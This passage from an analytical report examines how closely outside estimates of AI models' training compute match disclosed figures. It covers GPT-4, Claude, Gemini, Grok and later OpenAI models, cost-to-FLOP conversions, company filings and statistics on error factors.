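Inflection, another AI developer, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is a possible second source for GPT-4's figure. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that percentage implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but Epoch AI lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25. Inflection had reported that figure for its previous model, Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes Inflection-2.5 used at least as much because it scores better on a range of benchmarks.

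Dividing 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP by 40% gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, only 1.2 times the usual estimate. But the 1.0 × 10^25 figure is an assumption, and not an especially safe one, because newer models often score better without using more compute.

A bigger problem with using the 40% is that Inflection may have calculated it from an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. Inflection knew its own compute but had no obvious access to OpenAI's records, and SemiAnalysis's figure had been circulating for eight months when Inflection made the comparison in March 2024. If Inflection divided its own total by that figure, then dividing the same total by 40% would return SemiAnalysis's number, whatever GPT-4 really took. In that case, the statement would help estimate Inflection-2.5's compute but provide no check on GPT-4's.

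Nvidia's remarks in 2024 about a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters are more suggestive, because Nvidia makes the chips and could plausibly have learned the size from OpenAI or Microsoft. It could also have read the figure in the press. If Nvidia did have independent knowledge and meant GPT-4, the remarks would make the rest of the leak more credible, since an informant who was right about one unusual detail is more likely to be right about others. But they would not confirm the number of active parameters or training tokens, and compute depends on both. With 13 trillion tokens, a model that used all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 6.5 times SemiAnalysis's figure.

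One statement comes from inside OpenAI, where the true figure is known. *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's page of notes on that later model, quotes a speaker in an OpenAI video who said that the company treated each major GPT number as "a 100x increment". OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, and a hundred times that is 3.1 × 10^25, or 1.5 times SemiAnalysis's total. The agreement is encouraging but very loose. The speaker called the increment a convention, and the 100 may include gains from better training methods, which would make the increase in raw compute smaller. SemiAnalysis's figure is 68 times GPT-3's compute, and a round "100x" could describe that about as well as it could describe an increase of 150 times.

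Some people on forums have also compared GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is about as capable as the original GPT-4. A mixture-of-experts model can reach the same level with less compute than a dense one like Llama, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP seems reasonable to them for GPT-4. This argument uses some evidence from outside the leak, because Meta published its own figures. But it relies on the leak for the mixture-of-experts design, and it doesn't account for the two years between the training runs. Methods improved in that time, so GPT-4 should have needed more compute to reach the same level. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this increase is larger than the saving from mixture-of-experts. The comparison makes 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP hard to believe but cannot distinguish 2 × 10^25 from 4 × 10^25.

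### OpenAI's prediction-error scores

In November 2026, OpenAI released new information about GPT-4's pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the 2023 graphs, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

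The post's text gives no FLOP figure for GPT-4 or any other model, and its chart plots the scores by date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the disclosure but wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

An outsider also can't convert the scores into compute. The constant missing from the 2023 graph is still missing, and the new scores may not use the same test data. Comparing GPT-4 with OpenAI's other models doesn't help much, because a lower loss can come from better methods or better data as well as from more compute. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, though they came out nearly three years apart. Reading compute directly from the scores would imply that OpenAI used about the same amount for both.

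He also mentions that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, but OpenAI switched to another with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That would not affect the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it could distort estimates of GPT-4's compute based on later models.

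### What would settle the question

We can't use GPT-4 to measure how often outside estimates are right, because OpenAI has not disclosed a figure to compare them with. If we treated SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP as the true value, Epoch AI's error factor would be 1.02, one of the lowest in the record. But Epoch AI's estimate may be little more than a copy of the same information.

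OpenAI could settle how much compute GPT-4's training used by stating the total FLOP and which stages of training it covers. The number of active parameters together with the number of tokens would also be enough, as would chip-hours together with the number format and the utilization over the whole run. These figures could come from a paper or from internal records, such as a training log, made public through a lawsuit.

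OpenAI could also reveal GPT-4's training compute indirectly, by publishing a FLOP figure for any of the smaller models in the 2023 report's graphs. The graphs show each of those models' compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. If a model with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute took 2 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25.

Even then, the estimates would not all deserve the same credit. SemiAnalysis's sources may have had access to OpenAI's records, so if OpenAI confirmed 2.15 × 10^25, this would show that the leak was accurate, but not that outsiders can estimate the compute of a closed model. The forum calculation would be a better test of that, since its author worked from a bank's note and a guess at the utilization before the leak appeared. Compared with the confirmed figure, it would be off by a factor of 1.4.

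## Other closed models: checks against statements about cost, hardware and relative scale

Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have released major models without disclosing training compute in FLOP. Their executives have sometimes mentioned what a training run cost, how many chips it used or how it compared in scale with an earlier model. Converting these remarks into FLOP requires assumptions, such as the price of a chip-hour, so a mismatch with an outside estimate may come from the conversion rather than the estimate.

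### Two models with a known cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of training 41 large models. To check their method, they looked for models with independent evidence on both cost and computing resources, and found only OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B.

They estimated each cost in two ways. The rental estimate multiplies chip-hours by the price a cloud company charges. The ownership estimate is the value the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity. For the largest models, rental estimates were about twice the ownership estimates on average.

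| Model | Actual cost | Rental estimate | Ownership estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million (1.3 times too low) | $0.7 million (2.8 times too low) |
| BLOOM-176B | about $1.2 million | $1.99 million (1.7 times too high) | $0.8 million (1.5 times too low) |

The OPT-175B cost comes from Meta's training logbook, which lists 793.5 hours at roughly $2,500 an hour. The BLOOM cost is less certain. BLOOM's developers had a grant of about €3 million for the whole project, and the largest model used 37% of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues assigned it 37% of the grant.

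An analyst working from a statement about cost has to convert dollars to compute. For BLOOM, the rental estimate implies a price of $1.71 per A100-hour. Dividing $1.2 million by that price gives 700,000 chip-hours, but the developers used 1.16 million. An analyst who mistook the whole project's $3 million for the cost of the final run would get 1.75 million chip-hours, which is 1.5 times too high. Both calculations use the same price, so the results differ by a factor of 2.5 only because of what the cost covers.

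Two open projects from 2022 are weak evidence of what a large company pays. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for a few custom quotes and found that real prices can be substantially lower than listed prices.

### From a cost to FLOP

The conversion is the hardware method with one extra step:

training compute ≈ (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Suppose a developer spent $30 million on H100s at $2 an hour. That buys 15 million chip-hours. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, they come to:

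(15 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The next table varies the price and the utilization but keeps the cost at $30 million.

| Price per H100-hour | 30% utilization (FLOP) | 40% utilization (FLOP) | 50% utilization (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| $3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
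| $4 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The highest result is about 4.5 times the lowest, and the lowest is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Executives also tend to give vague figures. If "a few tens of millions" means anything from $20 million to $80 million, the range widens to 5.3 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 18. An 8-bit run could raise the upper end further.

What the speaker means by cost also matters. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the ownership cost at $40 million for the final run and $90 million for all computing during development. Buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million, 20 times the figure for the final run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed a cost of $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, but that might include experiments or salaries. Cottier and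 colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of development costs across four models, so an analyst who converts the entire sum into chip-hours could overestimate the compute by a factor of two from staff costs alone.

Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by using the cloud company Scaleway's rate to convert the reported cost into chip-hours. If Mistral AI paid a lower rate, it got more chip-hours and the estimate is too low.

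### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In January 2025, responding to rumors, Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". Recent reports had suggested billions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. He also denied that Anthropic had used a larger, unreleased model to produce training data for Sonnet.

Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, a method that did not depend on Amodei's remark. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that much compute would cost $51 million, which fits "a few $10M's". But this is an easy test to pass, because at the same price and utilization, any estimate from 1.4 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP would also fit, with a cost between $20 million and $80 million. Epoch AI also quotes the remark next to its figure, so it could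 have reconsidered an estimate that conflicted with it.

The agreement is some evidence against the rumors. At a cost of $1 billion, the training compute would have been about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 times Epoch AI's estimate. For this model, benchmark scores were a much better guide to compute than the press reports.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, Epoch AI started from Anthropic's remark about cost. Its estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP is close to the geometric midpoint of the range it derived, so the estimate's agreement with the remark isn't evidence of accuracy. Its closeness to the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't support either estimate, because both models cost "tens of millions" of dollars and almost any method of converting cost to compute would give similar figures.

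Epoch AI also bases its estimates for the Claude 4 models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of that model and that Claude Opus 4, being larger, probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It gives a range of 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its point estimate is near the top of that range. If the true value is near the bottom, the estimates for the newer models (5.0 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP) are probably too high as well.

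Amodei's remarks aren't all easy to reconcile. In a 2024 podcast reported by Tom's Hardware, he said current models cost about $100 million, which converts to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. He may have been thinking of larger models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or counting more than the final training run.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and an analyst on an online forum estimates 8 × 10^25. Google has not published a total, so neither estimate has a known error factor. However, the estimates differ by a factor of 1.6, so at least one must be off by a factor of √1.6 (about 1.26) or more. Both would be off by exactly that factor if the true value were their geometric mean, but both could be off by far more.

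Most of the gap may come from the chip count. The forum analyst cited two secondhand reports, one of about 77,000 TPU v4 chips and another of 14 groups of 4,096, or 57,344. Cottier and colleagues put the speed of a TPU v4 at 28% of an H100's. At 40% utilization for 90 days, the smaller count gives 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the larger one 6.6 × 10^25. Reaching 8 × 10^25 with 77,000 chips at the same utilization would take about 108 days.

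These calculations assume the duration, so the match between 4.9 × 10^25 and Epoch AI's figure is not a confirmation. Epoch AI's figure could also be lower than the forum analyst's because Epoch AI combined hardware details with an estimate from benchmark scores.

Gemini also shows that when a developer makes its own chips, converting even its true internal cost to compute at market prices can give a badly wrong estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final run cost Google $30 million in hardware value and energy, less than OpenAI's $40 million for GPT-4, mainly because a TPU cost Google only about $5,000. At a market price of $2 per H100-hour, $30 million converts to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

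### Grok-2 and Grok-3

The estimates for xAI's models rely heavily on what xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, have said about them. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, the highest figure in its list. In its data, Grok-3 was the first model above 10^26 FLOP.

Musk said that Grok-2 had used fewer than 8,000 chips. If they were H100s running at 40% utilization, 8,000 of them would need 110 days to reach the estimated 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate is possible but would require a long run. xAI also showed a chart that placed Grok-2's compute slightly above GPT-4's. That would support the estimate if xAI knew GPT-4's compute. More likely, xAI had to use an outside estimate, in which case the chart adds no information about GPT-4 and only shows Grok-2's compute relative to an unconfirmed number.

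Musk has made conflicting statements about Grok-3. Tom's Hardware reported his claim that its pretraining used 100,000 H100s and 10 times as much compute as Grok-2's, but he has also given a factor of 15. Multiplying Epoch AI's Grok-2 estimate by these factors gives 3.0 × 10^26 and 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's Grok-3 estimate is close to the higher figure. The forum analyst preferred the lower one and suggested that the 15 might refer to the number of chips.

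The schedule allows either figure. According to the forum analyst, xAI had its first 100,000 H100s ready in early September 2024 and finished pretraining by January 2025. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and 4.2 × 10^26 in 122 days. Reaching 4.6 × 10^26 in 122 days would require 44% utilization with no lost time, which is ambitious for a new cluster of record size. That total would be easier to reach if xAI did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision.

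Epoch AI's estimate for the next model, Grok-4, assumes 246 million H100-hours, a number Epoch AI worked out from details about Grok-3 and a guess at how far xAI had scaled up. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, those hours come to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3. To match that figure, the chips would have to run at more than 52% of the 16-bit peak, or partly in 8-bit. Epoch AI labels its Grok-3 estimate "High-precision", but the estimate depends on choices that could easily shift it by a factor of 1.5.

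xAI later opened the weights of Grok-2, which might seem to offer a real test. Without the number of training tokens, though, an analyst can only work out how many the estimate would require. If Grok-2 had 100 billion active parameters, for example, 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP would mean 50 trillion tokens, more than three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A result like that would cast doubt on the estimate. It wouldn't refute it without a statement from xAI about the training data.

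### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest case of Epoch AI publishing inconsistent figures. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the model, about three times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute it inferred from benchmark scores.

In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training cost from the cluster's size and the training time, saying it had more evidence about these than about the model's FLOP. It estimated the cluster's size from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another organization's estimate. Its 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At 40% utilization, those inputs imply far more compute than the list does.

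| Basis | Implied compute (FLOP) | Ratio to the list's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 40,000 chips for 90 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.9 |
| Geometric middle of both ranges | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 chips for 165 days | 5.6 × 10^26 | 8.8 |

The two extreme rows somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. Even so, the list's figure is well below the lowest row's estimate. The middle of the hardware ranges gives an estimate 4.1 times the list's figure, so at least one of the two must be off by a factor of two or more. If the hardware estimate is right, the list's figure is about four times too low and wrongly puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to adopt.

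Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in its main text, while a footnote gives an expected cost slightly below Grok-4's $500 million. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, $200 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and $500 million buys 3.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI offered the $200 million as an illustration, so the higher figure isn't a formal revision. But both amounts are well above the $90 million that 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost on the same assumptions.

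OpenAI's remarks favor the higher estimates. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said in a video that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than "was available as part of one cluster", according to Lockwood's notes. A run of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed only about 16,000 H100s for just under four months, and Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on a single cluster of that size. OpenAI may not have had such a cluster free, but the remark fits a much larger run better.

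The convention that each full GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute supports the same conclusion. By that convention, GPT-4.5 would have used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the usual figure for GPT-4 is right. Lockwood also suggests that GPT-4.5's price reflects its size. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. A price includes a profit margin, so this is weaker evidence than the remark about clusters.

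The benchmark method usually overestimates the compute of newer models, but it probably underestimated GPT-4.5's, because the model was less capable than its compute would suggest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes its release as "widely seen as disappointing" and quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

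Estimates for GPT-4o disagree in the same way, but by less. The list gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's spending analysis uses a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. The forum analyst arrived at 10^26, 2.6 times the list's figure, by guessing that OpenAI used 32,000 H100s for three months. That is roughly the number of H100s in one of the three buildings at Goodyear. Here the hardware estimate could be the wrong one, since a company can own a cluster of that size without using all of it to train one model for three months.

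### GPT-5

Epoch AI has argued that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it gave no FLOP figure with this claim. The argument rests mainly on changes in post-training, the stages after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning techniques made extra post-training so much more valuable that a model could match another's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

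In Epoch AI's example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with post-training at $2 million in both cases. Epoch AI describes the factor of ten as a rough estimate from limited data that varies with the benchmark.

This explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the computing power for experiments at that scale, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. The argument seems plausible, but it is an inference from OpenAI's incentives, and OpenAI has not published figures to test it.

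The ranking covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's annual spending on research computing was rising from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. A report that GPT-5 cost more than GPT-4.5 would therefore contradict the ranking only if it also covered just the final training runs.

If Epoch AI is right, extrapolating from earlier models would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth. That projection would be at least 3.8 times too high if GPT-5 used no more than GPT-4.5, taken here as 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

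### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed more about the hardware for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, than it had for GPT-4. The company said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had used "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both companies should know the number, since Nvidia sold the chips and OpenAI ran them, but Huang may only have repeated OpenAI's figure.

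Neither company gave the training time, the number format or the total FLOP. A chip of this type has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, 7.8 × 10^26 in 90 days and 1.0 × 10^27 in 120 days. Training in 8-bit could as much as double those totals. The chip count therefore makes a total near 10^27 plausible but doesn't establish it.

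Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. It gives no source for the training time. The cost is 100,000 chips multiplied by that time and by $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so a FLOP estimate based on the cost would depend on the same unsourced training time.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* contains a much larger error. The headline correctly refers to GPUs, but the article describes the hardware as more than 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a compute estimate based on the racks would assume 7.2 million GPUs and be 72 times too high.

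OpenAI's statements allow two modest tests of earlier work. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI confirmed this a year later, if "largest" refers to compute. The prediction was fairly safe because OpenAI was already building much bigger data centers, but Epoch AI published it in advance and it could have been wrong.

The other test concerns the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer. GPT-4.5 must then have used 100,000 or fewer, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 40,000 to 100,000. The remark doesn't narrow that range, so the true number could still be less than half of Epoch AI's upper figure.

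The convention that each full step means a hundredfold increase in compute no longer holds. Two such steps up from GPT-4 would require about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take 100,000 of these chips more than 25 years at full speed.

### What the listing documents add

In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus with its finances, which companies must do to sell shares to the public in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. These company-wide totals include the cost of running Claude for customers as well as every experiment and training run.

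*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) breaks down the $8.95 billion further. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that free access cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

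An analyst would still have to guess what share of the $5.93 billion went to any one model. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges puts GPT-4.5's final run at about $390 million, or 8% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. At the same share, Anthropic's final run would have cost about $470 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a single large model takes about 2.2 times the compute of its final run. By that ratio, if the whole $5.93 billion went to developing one model, its final run would have cost $2.7 billion, nearly six times the $470 million figure, and the filing is compatible with both.

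Even with the right share, the conversion to FLOP would be uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but doesn't say how many of each. The H100 price that analysts usually apply may not suit any of Anthropic's recent models, and the conversions for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet are uncertain for the same reason.

SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has also published a prospectus. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, it shows that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The contract covers a site rather than a training run, but it implies a price of about $7.80 per chip-hour, nearly four times the usual $2. If the newsletter has the terms right, dividing Anthropic's recent spending by $2 per chip-hour would greatly overstate its compute. The contract doesn't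 show how long xAI used the site for Grok-3 or at what utilization.

These accounts don't give the cost or total FLOP of any single training run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from a close reading of the prospectus. They cover Anthropic's cash, profits and roughly $800 billion in commitments for future computing, but not the training of any individual model. The accounts also don't compare the filings with earlier outside estimates of training compute.

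The filings are better suited to testing estimates of what whole companies use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) appeared in September, several weeks before Anthropic's prospectus, and presents estimates of the computing capacity of five large AI developers. If any of them later publishes its spending, analysts could compare that figure with the estimate, provided they can agree on what the company paid per chip.

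## How often estimates land within a factor of two, three and ten

Most of the usable evidence comes from Epoch AI's held-out test. All seven of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true training compute, and most were within a factor of three. Estimates published before the developer's own figure were less accurate, but there are only two, and one is for a research project rather than a released model. None of these cases involves a closed model, so the results don't directly measure accuracy on the models people most want to estimate.

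### The cases that count

| Model | Estimate | True value | Error factor | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 490,000 chip-hours | 101,000 chip-hours | 4.9 | dated |
| Google's architecture search | 2.2 million chip-hours | 117,000 chip-hours | 18.7 | dated, not a released model |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 | held-out |
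| Qwen-2 | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 | held-out |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 | held-out |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 | held-out |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 | held-out |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 | held-out |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with its family | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 | held-out |

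The first two rows use chip-hours because the comparison is most reliable in that unit. In FLOP, the estimate for R1-Zero was probably off by a factor of more than ten, and the estimate for the architecture search was off by a factor of about 26.

| Kind of test | Cases | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, released model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in chip-hours, probably 0 in FLOP |
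| Dated, architecture search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake, because the two kinds of test are probably biased in opposite directions. Google's researchers wrote a detailed correction of the architecture search estimate because it was famous and badly wrong. Accurate estimates rarely get that kind of attention, so the known dated cases may include too many misses. In the held-out test, the researchers knew the answers and worked with well-documented models, which probably makes the results look better than they would elsewhere.

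The two calculation methods agreed within a factor of 1.6 on all five documented runs. Adding these recalculated runs to the held-out test would raise the share within a factor of two from 57% (4 of 7) to 75% (9 of 12), but the developers had supplied the parameters, token counts and chip-hours. Scoring R1 as a whole would similarly turn a miss into a hit, because DeepSeek had already published the inputs for the pretraining.

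Estimates can also seem more accurate than they are if they are checked against other estimates instead of disclosed figures, as they would have to be for GPT-4. Morand and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they checked their estimates of carbon footprints. Their estimate for GPT-4 was 15,000 metric tons, close to the reference figure of 12,000 to 15,000, but that figure was itself an estimate. For BLOOM, they got 220 metric tons, compared with a published range of 50 to 80. They attribute the overestimate to their assumptions about where the model was trained and how the electricity was generated.

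### What so few cases can show

All seven estimates in the test were within a factor of ten, but the true rate could be much lower than 100%. If only 65% of such estimates were that close, seven independent ones would all be within a factor of ten about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate as low as about 65% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The other two rates are even less certain:

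| Result | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 within a factor of 2 | 57% | 23% | 87% |
| 5 of 7 within a factor of 3 | 71% | 34% | 95% |
| 7 of 7 within a factor of 10 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

Each bound below 100% is a one-sided 95% bound. The test doesn't show whether a typical benchmark-based estimate is within a factor of two, because the true rate could be well above or well below half.

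These bounds assume that the seven rows are independent, but Llama 3.1 405B appears in two of them. Counting it once leaves six estimates, all within a factor of ten, and lowers the bound to 61%. The rows also share reference models, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the seven rows were only as informative as four independent tests, the bound would be 47%.

The two dated estimates show even less. Both missed by more than a factor of three, but two independent misses are compatible with a true hit rate as high as 78%. Showing that at least 90% of estimates fall within a given range would take 29 independent hits with no misses.

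### Fitting a distribution to the errors

We can fit a distribution to the errors and use the average error to calculate the probability that an estimate falls within any range. We define *e* as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true value. An exact estimate has *e* = 0, and estimates of double and half the true value have errors of equal size. We assume *e* is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the ratio is log-normal. This is a natural choice when many independent errors multiply together.

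The average size of *e*, ignoring its sign, is then about 0.80σ. Setting this equal to ln 2.2, which is 0.79, gives σ = 0.99. The share of estimates within a factor of *k* is:

2Φ(ln *k* / σ) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table compares the predictions with the held-out test.

| Assumed typical error factor | Within 2 | Within 3 | Within 10 |
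|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, Epoch AI's average | 52% | 73% | 98% |
| 1.97, geometric mean of the seven rows | 59% | 80% | 99% |
| 3.0, if closed models are harder | 39% | 58% | 91% |
| Observed in the held-out test | 57% | 71% | 100% |

The first row predicts that 3.6, 5.1 and 6.9 of the seven estimates would land within a factor of two, three and ten, respectively, and the test had 4, 5 and 7. This close match isn't independent evidence, because the distribution comes from the same seven errors. With so few cases, the second row fits about as well.

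The second row is also the more consistent calculation. The formula requires a geometric mean, which suits ratios, but Epoch AI's 2.2 matches the arithmetic mean of the seven error factors, so using it slightly overstates the spread. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from having only seven cases, and the wider spread is safer to use if closed models are harder to estimate.

The fit assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. Five of the seven estimates were too high, and their geometric average was 1.4 times the true value. That could easily be chance in such a small sample, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high for newer models.

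Another assumption is that very large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. The seven rows can't test this, but Li's held-out test on the parameter counts of 93 open models offers some evidence. Its median error factor was 1.48. A log-normal distribution with that median would put 94% of the estimates within a factor of three, but Li found only 86%. The worst estimate was seven times too high, an error the distribution predicts for only about one model in 1,200. If compute errors follow the same pattern, the predicted 98% within a factor of ten is too high.

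### Do Epoch AI's confidence bands hold up?

Epoch AI's bands are supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Testing this would require collecting entries that Epoch AI labeled before the developer disclosed a figure, then counting how many of the disclosed figures fell within the bands. No one appears to have published such a study. Epoch AI explains in its documentation how it chooses a label but doesn't report how often the bands have been right.

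The entries with the wider bands, labeled Likely or Speculative, can't be scored yet because none of the 128 in Morand and colleagues' copy of the database is among the known dated cases.

The other 323 entries with a compute figure, about 72%, were presumably mostly Confident. Many could be compared with a developer's figure, but the two would almost certainly agree where Epoch AI copied the figure or calculated it from published inputs. Entries with known chip-hours but unknown utilization would provide a more useful test. The five documented runs resemble these entries, and all five hardware estimates were well within the factor of three allowed for Confident estimates. That is encouraging, but even if the runs were independent, the true share of such estimates within that range could be as low as 55%.

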